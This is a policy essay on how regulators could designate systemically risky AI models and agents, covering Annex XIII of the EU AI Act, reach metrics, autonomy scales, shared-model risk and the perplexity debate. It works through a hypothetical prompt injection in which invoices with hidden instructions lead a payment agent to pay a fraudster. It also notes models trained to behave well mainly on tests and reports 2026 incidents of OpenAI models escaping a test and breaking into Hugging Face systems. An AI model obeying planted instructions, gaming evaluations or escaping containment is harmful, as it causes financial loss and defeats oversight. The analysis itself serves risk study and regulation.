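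This arrangement partly defeats its own purpose, because a mediocre model that was unusually good at biology might pass the quick check and never reach the test that would reveal that ability. The safety tests are also immature. Vanschoren describes research on manipulation and loss of control as early-stage and warns that many safety benchmarks cover only narrow topics.

The dual trigger would also change what designation means. The Basel score leaves out the likelihood of failure, whereas a safety benchmark measures something close to the likelihood of harm. If a low rate of harmful answers kept a model out of the systemic-risk class, its developer would have a reason to make it safer, but also a reason to train it to behave well mainly on the tests.

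### The seven criteria in Annex XIII

The Commission's power to designate a model by decision gives it a way around the limits of the compute threshold. Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Annex, which predates the July 2026 consolidation, lists seven criteria:

| Point | Criterion | Number given |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Number of parameters | None |
| (b) | Quality or size of the training data | None |
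| (c) | Training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time or energy use | None |
| (d) | Types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences | None |
| (e) | Benchmarks and evaluations of capability, including autonomy, scalability and access to tools | None |
| (f) | Impact on the EU market through reach | Presumed high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU |
| (g) | Registered end-users | None |

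The first three criteria, points (a) to (c), overlap heavily. Training compute is roughly six times the parameters multiplied by the tokens, so a model trained with little compute usually has few parameters, little data or both. This resembles the correlation between size and the other Basel indicators, but here it works against designation, because the Commission mainly needs this route for models below the compute threshold, and those models will tend to score low on all three. The Commission will usually have to base their designation on the other four criteria.

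Point (d) covers a model's types of input and output. A model that designs proteins might deserve attention at a much smaller scale than one that writes text, and the Annex allows a different threshold for each type.

Point (e) matters most for agents. It covers how many tasks a model can do without extra training, how well it learns new ones, "its level of autonomy and scalability", and the tools it can use. In its published answers on AI agents, the European Commission says that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" when it designates a model, but adds that its thinking on agents is still preliminary. Neither the Annex nor these answers includes a scale for measuring autonomy.

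Tools are also awkward to treat as a property of a model, because they can vary between products. The same model may have no tools in a customer-service chatbot but have access to a company credit card in a purchasing agent, and the developer may not know about the card. The criterion works better when the developer supplies the tools than when its customers do, which raises the question of whether a law should designate the model or the product built on it.

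Under point (f) of the Annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The presumption settles only one of seven criteria, and the Commission must still make an overall assessment before placing the model in the systemic-risk class. The count includes every registered business user with access, whether it tried the model once or runs its payments through it.

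Recital 111 suggests that a model could qualify through reach alone, since it refers to high-impact capabilities "or" a significant impact on the market. The Act's definition of systemic risk is narrower because it requires a risk specific to high-impact capabilities. A widely used but mediocre model fits the recital better than the definition, but the definition is in the binding articles. The Commission's designation of such a model would be easier to defend if it relied on evidence of both reach and capabilities.

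The Annex has no weights, formula or pass mark. Banks and platforms can predict designation, but an AI developer with 12,000 business users and a fairly autonomous model can't tell from the Annex whether to expect it. The Commission's discretion lets it respond to a model that is dangerous in an unusual way, but also leaves each decision open to the kind of challenge MetLife won in the United States.

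### Counting a model's users

The Annex counts registered users, but many people use a model without registering with its developer. A company that publishes its model for anyone to download may have no user records. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that would cover these models too.

Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. Anyone who offers a model to users, whether its developer or a hosting company, would report monthly figures to the regulator. For websites and apps, the figure would be the number of registered users who made more than a set number of requests that month, or the number of separate IP addresses if people can use the service without an account. For APIs, which let other programs call the model, it would be the number of customers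 who made more than a set number of requests. Röttger and colleagues leave the minimum number of requests open, but want it above one to exclude people who only tried the model once.

The regulator would add up the figures for each model. If 30 hosting companies each served the same downloadable model to 100,000 people, its reach would be 3 million, even though no single company had a large audience. People who use the model through more than one company would be counted more than once, but Röttger and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible.

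They suggest two user thresholds. A company would have to report once it served thousands of users, which they expect would cover hundreds of companies. Reach would count towards a model's systemic risk only at a much higher level, probably millions of users. They can't be more exact because hardly any public data exist on how many people in the EU use each model, so they suggest collecting reports for several months before setting the numbers.

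Röttger and colleagues decided against using public information, such as downloads or internet searches, because this kind of popularity is a poor indicator of use and is easy to inflate. They also rejected surveys because the Act applies to models, and people may know that they use ChatGPT but seldom know which model and version produced the answer.

They are concerned about bias. If a widely used model slants its answers on politics or repeats stereotypes about women, each conversation does little harm, but millions of them could shift public opinion. They judge this harm less severe than a catastrophe caused by a highly capable model, but "almost certainly" already happening. It does not require an advanced model, so a compute threshold could miss it.

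Röttger and colleagues' definition, like the Digital Services Act's, fits agents poorly because it excludes people whom a model affects indirectly, such as a job applicant whom an automated system rejects. They argue that counting these people would put every internet user within reach of every major model. They also set aside models in critical settings such as hospitals, finance and infrastructure, where even a few users could cause serious harm. These omissions are reasonable in a study of bias, but they would exclude many of the agents that matter most.

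Röttger and colleagues also leave open whether the Act lets the Commission demand monthly reports from companies that only host someone else's model. If it does not, their method would depend on voluntary cooperation for the downloadable models it was meant to include.

### The procedure in Article 52

*Article 52* (European Commission online edition) requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the capability condition, or of learning that it will. If the Commission discovers an unreported model, it can designate it as having systemic risk.

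When notifying the Commission, the provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. It might argue, for example, that a training run used 2 × 10^25 FLOP but went badly and produced a weak model. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the model stays in the class if the Commission finds the arguments insufficient. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer.

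Banks and platforms cannot escape designation by proving that they are safe, but the AI Act lets model providers rebut the presumption of systemic risk. This option is sensible because the threshold is only indirectly linked to harm, although proving the absence of a loosely defined risk may be nearly impossible.

The Commission can designate a model under Annex XIII on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it on general-purpose AI. Because Article 52 uses the word "may", an alert does not oblige the Commission to designate the model.

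A provider can ask for such a designation to be reassessed after six months, and again six months after each refusal. The request must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. Article 52 has no matching procedure for models that entered the class through the compute threshold. Such a model would probably lose the presumption if the Commission raised the threshold above its training compute.

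The Commission can also amend Annex XIII by delegated act to specify and update the criteria. It could probably use this power to define autonomy more precisely or to add a second numerical presumption alongside the one for business users. That would bring the Annex somewhat closer to the Basel method without new legislation.

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published this list or announced any designation under Annex XIII. Outsiders therefore can't check which models are in the class, although they can do this for banks and platforms.

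The scientific panel's members took up their posts in June 2026, ten months after the rules for general-purpose models began to apply. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes the panel's work up to 23 November 2026, including questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped containment. It mentions the first enforcement actions under the Act, but no alert about a model that the Commission should designate.

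## Which properties of an AI agent should count towards designation?

An agent should count towards designation mainly for the actions it takes without a person's approval and those that are hard to undo. Regulators could measure these in amounts, such as the value of the payments that agents make unattended. Annex XIII mentions autonomy and tools but has no scale for either. Researchers have proposed scales, but these mostly sort single agents into levels. A regulator can't add up levels the way the Basel Committee adds up payments, and the scales don't measure the risk that thousands of agents built on one model will fail together.

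### Levels of autonomy and of action

In 2025 Feng and co-authors proposed five levels of autonomy, each named after the role that remains for the person. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, adapt this scale and add five levels for what an agent can see and change:

| Level | Autonomy (the person's role) | Range of action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator: commands each sub-task | Works only on the material it receives |
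| 2 | Collaborator: plans and works alongside the agent | Uses safe local tools, with no access to outside systems |
| 3 | Consultant: confirms the direction of the agent's plan | Reads outside sources but can't change them |
| 4 | Approver: consents to consequential actions | Makes outside changes that are cheap to undo |
| 5 | Observer: monitors and can intervene | Makes outside changes that are costly to undo, such as payments |

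An agent can rank high on one scale and low on the other. Safin and Balta describe an agent that continuously scans new legislation and posts briefings to an internal dashboard. The agent is highly autonomous, but they consider it acceptable even under strict rules because it can't alter any official record. A tool that sends a formal notice whenever an official tells it to is the opposite. A regime based only on autonomy would treat the legislation scanner like an agent that pays invoices unsupervised.

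### Four properties and how to measure them

The most direct indicator of freedom from human approval is the number or value of consequential actions that an agent takes without anyone's consent. The business that uses the agent has this information because it sets the approval rules, and a company that hosts the agent may have it in its logs. Unattended running hours would be easier to collect but less useful, because an agent could empty a bank account in a minute, while the legislation scanner could run all year without taking a consequential action.

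Approval figures can also mislead, because people may approve whatever they see. Someone who approves 400 payments an hour spends nine seconds on each. A regulator could ask how long reviewers take and how often they refuse, and count the payments as unattended if the answers suggest that nobody is really checking them.

For tools and permissions, the total of the agents' spending limits and the number of outside systems in which they can change records are better indicators than a count of tools. Safin and Balta point out that another tool adds to an agent's agency only if it expands what the agent can accomplish. A command line is a single tool, but it lets an agent do almost anything the computer can. The business that grants the agents' permissions has a list of them, and its bank and software suppliers could confirm much of it.

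Permissions show what an agent could do, which may be far more than it does. A wholesaler might set a limit of €500,000 a month for an agent that never spends more than €20,000. The limit overstates the agent's ordinary activity but is a fair measure of the possible loss if a criminal takes control of the agent. The Basel measure of exposures includes commitments to lend for a similar reason, since a bank may have to honour them at the worst moment.

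Testers often express the length and complexity of an agent's tasks in human working time. They report how long a skilled person would need for the longest tasks that the agent completes about half the time. Developers and outside testers have these results, but the results don't show whether customers use the agent for such work. The total hours of human work that agents complete unattended would measure actual use.

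Task length is probably the weakest of the four properties as a sign of harm. Translating a long novel takes a person months and endangers hardly anyone, while a mistaken bank transfer takes seconds and can do more harm. Measuring length by the agent's steps instead of human time would give an inefficient agent a higher score than an efficient one that does the same job. Length still matters in one respect, because an early mistake in a longer task has more time to spread before a person checks the result.

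Safin and Balta stress that reversibility is a property of the action, not of whoever authorised it. A manager's signature doesn't make a payment easier to recover. A regulator could add up the value of an agent's payments and count its final filings and permanent deletions. Payment companies and public registries keep their own records of many of these actions, which makes the figures easier to verify, but the records may not show that an agent was involved.

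Companies could game this indicator by relabelling actions. An agent that creates a pending record for a caseworker to review is safer than one that submits the final version, so a company might call its payments "pending" and release them automatically after a minute. An action can also do lasting damage even if it is technically reversible. If an agent wrongly cancels an order and reinstates it a month later, a small supplier may already be bankrupt.

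### Why a score needs volumes

Autonomy levels are ranks, so they can't be meaningfully added. An agent at level 4 isn't twice as autonomous as one at level 2, and two agents at level 2 aren't equivalent to one at level 4. A Basel-style score divides each firm's amount by the total for all firms, so it makes sense only for volumes such as payments, hours or records changed.

Suppose provider A's agents run at level 5 and make €40 million of payments a year, all without approval. Provider B's agents run at level 4 because a person must approve every large payment, but they make €3 billion of smaller payments a year without approval. If a regulator added up the levels, the total would be 9, and A would score 5,556 bp to B's 4,444. If it added up unapproved payments instead, the total would be €3.04 billion, and A would score 132 bp to B's 9,868. Adding up levels therefore ranks A above B, although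 B's agents move 75 times as much money without approval. Provider A could also double its contribution to the total of levels by selling the same agent under two names.

The share of an agent's actions that a person approves would fail as a criterion for designation because, like the wholesale funding ratio that the Basel Committee abandoned, it is a percentage and ignores the size of the business.

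Levels are still useful for deciding which actions to count. A regulator could add up the value of only those actions that are hard to undo (level 5 for range of action) and that no person approved. This single indicator covers approval, reversibility and the permissions an agent actually uses.

The value of an agent's payments would not be enough by itself, because many harms involve no payment, such as when an agent rejects job applicants or deletes medical records. A regulator would need to count such actions separately, and then decide how many rejected applicants count as much as €1 million of payments. Payments could also be counted twice. If a purchasing agent instructs a second agent to pay a supplier, both may record the payment, so the rules would have to assign it to one of them.

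### The AI Agent Index as a working test

A regulator could avoid weights by requiring an agent to meet several criteria at once. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used such a test to choose which AI products to document, though the index has no legal force.

| Group | Rule | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | All four | Autonomy of at least level 2; at least three tool calls without help; write access to a computer and a choice of tools; ability to handle vague instructions and new tasks |
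| Impact | At least one | 10,000 internet searches, or 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub for open-source projects; a developer worth at least $1 billion; a developer that belongs to certain industry groups or has signed certain safety commitments |
| Practicality | All three | Available to the public; usable without software engineering skills; suitable for general-purpose tasks |

Staufer and colleagues screened 95 candidates as of 31 December 2025, and 30 passed. Twelve, including ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code, were chat applications with tools. Thirteen were platforms on which businesses build agents for their own work, and five were agents that operate a web browser or a whole device.

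Under this test, unlike a composite score, strength in one group can't make up for weakness in another. A product that only chats fails, however valuable its developer. Banks are designated by composite score, so one with very little custody business can still become a G-SIB through its derivatives. Requiring all the groups suits agents fairly well, since an agent with high autonomy but no power to change things is mostly harmless.

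The cut-offs would need work before a regulator could use them. A shopping assistant that searches for a coat, puts it in a basket and pays has made three tool calls. The impact criteria measure fame and the developer's wealth instead of what agents do, so a little-used product from a billion-dollar company passes. The practicality criteria exclude agents built for a single line of work and agents that a company uses only internally. Staufer and colleagues reasonably excluded these because they wanted products with the broadest impact that outsiders could examine. But the purchasing agent that 4,000 wholesalers trust with up to €2 billion a month would fail for being too specialised.

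Autonomy also varies within a single product. Staufer and colleagues place ChatGPT Agent between levels 2 and 4, and note that a user may not expect a request in the same chat window to lead to real-world actions. On HubSpot's platform for building agents, a person works closely with the software while designing an agent, at levels 1 to 3, but the finished agent can run at level 5, starting by itself when a database changes. A regulator that assigned one level to each product would have to choose among the default setting, the most common one and the highest one.

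### What developers disclose

Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 pieces of information, including eight on safety and evaluation, about each of 30 agents. They found nothing public for 135 of the 240 safety entries. The share of empty entries was highest for business platforms (66%) and browser agents (60%), compared with 44% for chat applications. They found no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no information on testing by outsiders for 23.

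Even developers that publish safety tests usually test the underlying model rather than the agent, whose behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and instructions. Staufer and colleagues name only four agents whose developers published a safety report on the agent itself, though elsewhere they put the number at two. Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, was among the most autonomous products in their index, but they found no safety evaluation specific to it.

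Staufer and colleagues used only public sources and did not test the agents, so missing information doesn't prove that a developer did no testing. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 offered substantive comments. A regulator that had to score agents from public information would therefore be guessing about most of them.

Websites can't fill the gap by counting the agents that visit them, because only seven of the 30 agents had published, stable identifiers that a website could check. Six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers. Only ChatGPT Agent cryptographically signed its requests, which lets a website confirm where they came from. If other agents did the same, shops and banks could independently count what agents do, much as payment companies can confirm a bank's figures.

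The information companies hold is also scattered. HubSpot can't anticipate every use of its platform, and its customers can't inspect the model underneath. Reed and colleagues explain that a business using an AI system may not learn of a risk because suppliers keep it confidential, because they are unaware of it, or because it arises only when several companies' technologies interact. Even an honest supplier couldn't report that last kind of risk.

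### Agents that share a model

Measuring any single agent doesn't reveal the dangers of shared models. Staufer and colleagues found that almost all the agents they indexed relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. They warn that an outage, a price change or a decline in a model's safety could affect many products at once. Nine agents let customers choose between model suppliers, but this helps after an outage only if the customer has prepared a replacement.

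A regulator could measure this dependence by adding up volumes for each underlying model as well as for each product. Suppose 200 companies sell purchasing agents, and each handles 0.5% of all unattended payments. Each scores 50 basis points (bp), far below the Basel cut-off of 130. If 120 of them use the same model, that model scores 6,000 bp. Sellers generally know which model they use. The model's developer can see how often sellers call it, but not always what the calls are for.

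This total could still understate or overstate how similarly agents behave. Agents from two developers may make the same mistake because the developers trained their models on similar data, while two agents with the same model may behave differently because they have different instructions and tools. A more direct test would give many agents the same difficult situation, such as a false report that a large supplier had collapsed, and record how many reacted in the same way. Regulators would need access to the agents as businesses use them, since the instructions could change the result.

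### Nagaraj and Lee's model of a shared fault

The preliminary paper *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) shows mathematically why adding more agents doesn't dilute a shared fault. Nagaraj and Lee are Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity.

In one hypothetical case, each agent in a large fleet might take one irreversible harmful action. Normally, each agent has a small, independent probability of doing so. Occasionally, a shared fault, such as a flaw in a common model, raises that probability for only part of the fleet.

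They measure danger by expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst cases, for example the worst 1% of years. As the fleet grows, the expected shortfall per agent settles at a floor:

floor = L × b + L × g × (s − b) × (1 − c) × p ÷ t

L is the loss from one harmful action, b is the baseline probability of such an action, and s is its probability during a shared fault. The exposed share of the fleet is g, and c is the strength of prevention, from 0 to 1. The shared fault has probability p, and the average is taken over the worst fraction t of cases. The formula holds when p is no larger than t.

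In an invented example, a harmful action costs €1 million and has a baseline probability of 1% a year. A shared fault, which occurs in 0.5% of years, raises that probability to 21% for 60% of the fleet. There is no prevention, and the regulator looks at the worst 1% of years. The floor is €10,000 + €60,000 = €70,000 per agent. In half of those worst years the fault occurs and the loss averages €130,000 per agent, and in the other half the loss is about the usual €10,000.

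The number of agents doesn't appear in the formula. If the agents failed independently, the loss per agent in a huge fleet would be close to €10,000 even in bad years, because about the same fraction of agents would fail every year. With a shared fault, the loss per agent in a bad year is €70,000 whether the fleet has a hundred thousand agents or ten million, so the total loss grows with the fleet.

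If the fault stays as likely and as severe, operators in this model can reduce the extra €60,000 only by reducing the exposed share of the fleet or by preventing the harmful action, for instance by removing the agents' ability to take it. Halving the exposed share has the same effect as prevention of strength 0.5, and either lowers the floor to €40,000.

Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring can't remove the floor, but this follows from their definition of detection as something that happens after the irreversible action. In their terms, a monitor that stopped a suspicious payment before it left the bank would be prevention. The practical lesson is only that checks have to come before the action.

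A more diverse fleet could be less safe if its models failed more often. Suppose operators replaced the shared model with many different ones that had no common fault but failed independently 8% of the time instead of 1%. The floor would then be €80,000, worse than with the shared model. A regulator would need to know how reliable the alternatives were before pushing companies towards them.

### Agents that copy each other

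Agents can also behave alike because they respond to one another. Nagaraj and Lee add a term, λ, for the fraction of the other agents' average behaviour that each agent adds to its own. This multiplies the fleet's average harm by 1 ÷ (1 − λ), so harm doubles when λ is one half. By itself, this effect makes a large fleet's losses higher but not more erratic, because the independent shocks still average out.

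The result changes if agents copy each other more during a crisis. Suppose each agent's own harm averages €1,000, and λ rises from 0.2 in normal times to 0.6 under stress. Average harm across the whole fleet then doubles from €1,250 to €2,500, even if every agent uses a different model from a different supplier. Nagaraj and Lee suggest designing agents that don't defer more to others under stress, or dividing them into groups that interact only among themselves and face separate conditions.

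Evidence that AI agents copy each other is mixed. Nagaraj and Lee cite a 2025 study in which Hansen and Lee repeated a classic experiment on herding (following the crowd against one's own information) with language models in place of financial professionals. The models followed their own information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. But models explicitly told to maximise profit started to follow the crowd when doing so was profitable, and sometimes when it wasn't. Nobody has tested whether copying increases under stress, and Nagaraj and Lee call that assumption a conjecture.

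They also warn that all their numbers are illustrative and that estimating the real ones is an unsolved problem. Their work therefore supports measuring how much activity depends on each model, but a regulator can't use it to decide where to set a threshold.

### The dispute over perplexity

A single number for an AI system's power would be more convenient than measuring many properties. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested one, perplexity, as a basis for shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training, and *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues for using it to compare developers' models.

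Perplexity depends on the probability that the model gives to each word, or fragment of a word, that comes next in a text. If the model gives each one a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. If the probability rises to one half, perplexity falls to 2, which means the model predicts the text better. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, and they measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

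Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits they will not cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* includes this in a wider call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits are meant to slow the most advanced models, not to designate important ones, but the dispute is still a good test of whether one number can represent a complicated danger.

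Perplexity has an advantage over training compute because it also reflects better algorithms. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models that OpenAI had tested on part of its own code. The logarithm of perplexity had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. A compute threshold would miss whatever part of this improvement came from more efficient training.

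It also misses gains from later stages of training, in which models learn to reason through problems. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in between came from those later stages.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this his first objection. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, praises Pachocki for publishing the data and shares Anthropic's own, but notes that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, he compared loss with a composite capability score:

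| OpenAI model | Capability score | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 127 | Almost the same as o1 |
| o1 | 142.5 | Almost the same as GPT-4o |
| GPT-4.5 | 137 | Lower than o3 |
| o3 | 149 | Higher than GPT-4.5 |

A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) makes the same point with GPT-4o and o3, whose losses were about equal.

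Kaplan also argues that developers could easily cheat by changing the training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produces the letter Z could still be very capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to a letter that appears in the test. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. Honest changes, such as a new way of dividing text into fragments, can also make scores hard to compare.

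Kaplan also objects that if developers are not allowed to improve pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that behave in ways nobody intended. Alongside loss, he proposes tracking a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

Pachocki had already conceded part of this. He proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements" and, according to Larsen and colleagues, listed advances outside pretraining and the difficulty of comparing companies among the proposal's weaknesses. Larsen and colleagues consider the proposal incomplete and open to cheating, but they support it because developers could adopt an imperfect standard now and amend it later. That is a reasonable argument for a voluntary limit, provided companies correct the limit before they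 learn to work around it.

Kaplan's evidence also relies on a single number. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a capability index of this kind by assuming that each model has one underlying ability. Such an index includes the effects of reinforcement learning, so it is better for ranking finished models. It still can't show whether a model is good at evading monitors, so Kaplan wants to measure that separately.

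Neither number would identify an important agent. If the wholesaler's chatbot and purchasing agent use the same model, they have the same perplexity and capability score, but only the purchasing agent can spend the company's money. A count of unattended payments would separate them, though Kaplan's point about incentives applies to that too. If payments were the only indicator, companies could have their agents sign binding orders and leave the payment to a clerk, which would commit the same money but give the agents a score of zero.

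## Who should be designated, and what should designation require?

An AI agent usually depends on several firms, none of which has both the knowledge and the control needed to make it safe. A designation regime would therefore probably have to bind more than one of them and give each the duties it can carry out. Which firms it binds would depend on whether the law designates the model, the agent product built on it, the deployment at a particular customer, or a company as a whole.

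### One agent, three firms

Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model. A software company buys access to it, adds tools for reading invoices and sending payments, and sells the resulting agent to 40 banks. One bank uses it to pay bills for small-business customers and lets it send up to €5,000 at a time without approval. A fraudster then emails those customers invoices with hidden instructions to use a new account number. The agent follows the instructions and overnight makes 12,000 payments averaging €2,500, a loss of €30 million.

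The developer could have reduced the loss by training the model to ignore instructions buried in documents, the software company by blocking payments to unfamiliar accounts, and the bank by setting tighter limits. Reed and colleagues describe a similar chain and conclude that placing the whole legal burden on one party would make it liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. They would keep the regulated business that uses the agent (here the bank) primarily responsible. The others would share responsibility according to what they contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented.

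If the law designates the model, its developer bears the duties. This is efficient because one improvement to the model protects all 40 banks and every other product that relies on it. But the developer may not know that anyone has connected the model to a payment system, and most of the model's other uses may be harmless.

The agent product is closer to what people mean by "an AI agent". The software company chose the tools and the default settings, and it could add a check on new account numbers for every bank in one update. It may also be a small firm. If a threshold applied to each product, the company could easily split this one, selling the invoice reader and the payment tool separately to keep both below the threshold.

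The danger depends most directly on the deployment. The bank knows the spending limit, can cut off the agent's access in minutes, and already answers to a supervisor. But it can't inspect the model, and a loss of €30 million at one bank wouldn't threaten the financial system. If the same fraud cost all 40 banks that much on the same night, they would lose €1.2 billion in total. A regulator that examined the deployments one by one could miss that possibility.

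Designating a company covers all its models, products and internal projects, much as a Basel score covers a whole banking group, so a company can't escape designation by splitting a product in two. The law still has to specify which of the three companies to designate, and the largest may not be the one that decides how much money the agent can move.

### How the AI Act treats agents

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and AI systems, and an agent can fall under both. In *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt cite the Commission's view that an agent contains at least one general-purpose model and, because it usually has an interface, is also an AI system.

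The developer of a general-purpose model must document it and give information to companies that build on it. Article 55 adds four duties for models in the systemic-risk class. The developer must evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattack.

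A voluntary code of practice gives the details, and the Commission presumes that developers who follow it are complying with the Act. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the code requires every developer in the class to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also test the model over long sequences of actions with tools attached, and the code lists collusion between AI systems among the things to consider. A developer must restrict or withhold a model if its risks are unacceptable.

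The code therefore handles agents better than Article 55 alone. It would still do little about the invoice fraud, which isn't among the four risks. The developer would have to identify the fraud as a further systemic risk, which requires the danger to be specific to high-impact capabilities. Accepting a forged invoice is a weakness rather than a capability, and cheaper models may well share it.

The rules for systems fit the software company and the bank better, but most of them apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its intended use is in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents with significant effects can fall outside these core obligations, because classification depends on intended use and a general-purpose agent's use is hard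 to specify in advance. It is also unsettled whether authorities may consider how people actually use an agent, or only the use its provider claims to intend.

In the bank example, an agent that helps decide on a €2,000 consumer loan is high-risk because the list of high-risk uses includes judging whether a person is creditworthy. The list does not include paying invoices, so an agent that pays them is not high-risk, even if it can lose €30 million in a night.

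Draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026 would close part of the gap. A general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless its provider consistently excluded high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer wouldn't be enough if the same materials indicated that such uses were feasible and foreseeable. Oddly, an agent sold for any task could then be high-risk while one sold only for payments would not, even if the payments agent moved far more money.

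A customer can also move an agent into the high-risk class. If the bank began using the invoice agent to score loan applicants, the Act would treat the bank as the new provider. Under a 2026 amendment to Article 25, the software company would then have to supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the bank access for testing. The company is exempt if it has clearly specified that customers should not adapt the agent for high-risk use. Most suppliers will probably include that restriction in their contracts, so the bank may not get the help the amendment was meant to provide.

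None of the high-risk duties applies yet. EU legislators postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Until then, only the model's developer among the three firms can be subject to the Act's heavier duties.

### The case for designating companies

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, argues that laws on frontier AI (the most advanced systems) should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. The trigger might be a company's yearly spending on AI research or on computing. The paper estimates that five to ten American firms build such systems.

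Ball and Ramakrishnan argue, in part, that triggers based on models go out of date. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That month OpenAI released o1, much of whose ability came from reinforcement learning and from longer computation when answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models at mathematics and coding, but they think it would almost certainly have been below the bill's threshold.

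They also expect training compute to become harder to define. If a model keeps learning after release, regulators will have to decide whether all its later computation counts as training. If a developer uses a better design discovered by a covered model to train a cheaper one, regulators will have to decide whether the cheaper model is covered too. American states could answer these questions differently, so the same model could be regulated in one state but not in another.

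Some risks also aren't tied to a particular model. A developer may have to guard secret algorithms or watch for sabotage by its own staff. Dangerous abilities may appear during training, when nobody yet knows what the model can do. A rule that binds the company can require precautions at that stage, but a rule triggered by a dangerous property can't apply until someone finds that property.

These are good arguments for regulating frontier firms, but they don't easily apply to agents in general. A spending threshold would probably cover the developer in the bank example but not the software company, which doesn't train models. Ball and Ramakrishnan limit their proposal to frontier risks and accept that other rules may have a role.

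The spending trigger is another proxy. It can miss a company that builds a powerful model with cheaper methods, and it might catch a carmaker that has a large research budget but builds nothing dangerous. Regulators would also have to decide which salaries, chips and failed projects count as AI research, and companies near the threshold would have an incentive to classify some of them as something else. Heim and Koessler defend compute on the grounds that officials can measure it early and outsiders can check it, which is partly an argument against replacing it with spending.

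California's SB 53, passed in 2025, combines a compute test with a revenue test. Its heaviest duties apply to a developer that has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million of revenue in the previous year. Such a developer must publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents, and send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The revenue test gives developers with few sales lighter duties, even if their models are very powerful. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, counts three states with laws that require frontier safety frameworks.

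### Designating critical suppliers

Financial regulators can also reach technology companies by designating those that many banks depend on. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, supervisors consider how badly a supplier's failure would disrupt financial services, how important its customers are, whether those customers use it for critical functions, and how hard it would be to replace. Their first list, in November 2025, had 19 suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In the United Kingdom, the Treasury can designate a supplier whose failure could threaten financial stability, and regulators then oversee the services it provides to financial firms.

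These criteria suit the bank example. The software company might qualify because 40 banks use its agent for payments, even though it has few users and uses no training compute. The EU criteria also count indirect reliance through subcontractors, so the model's developer could qualify if enough financial software used its model. Counting indirect reliance is close to adding up agent activity by underlying model.

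The approach depends on a sector that already has a strong regulator, and nobody has the same power over an agent that thousands of wholesalers use. The duties also mainly concern resilience to outages and cyberattacks. An agent could meet an availability target while paying a fraudster, so a regime for agents would have to test what the service does as well as whether it keeps running.

### The incidents of 2026

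Two sets of incidents in 2026 involved agents that had no customers. In July, OpenAI models escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* attributes the incident mainly to a highly capable research model. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) described the model as an internal prototype that the company had never intended to release and had since deactivated.

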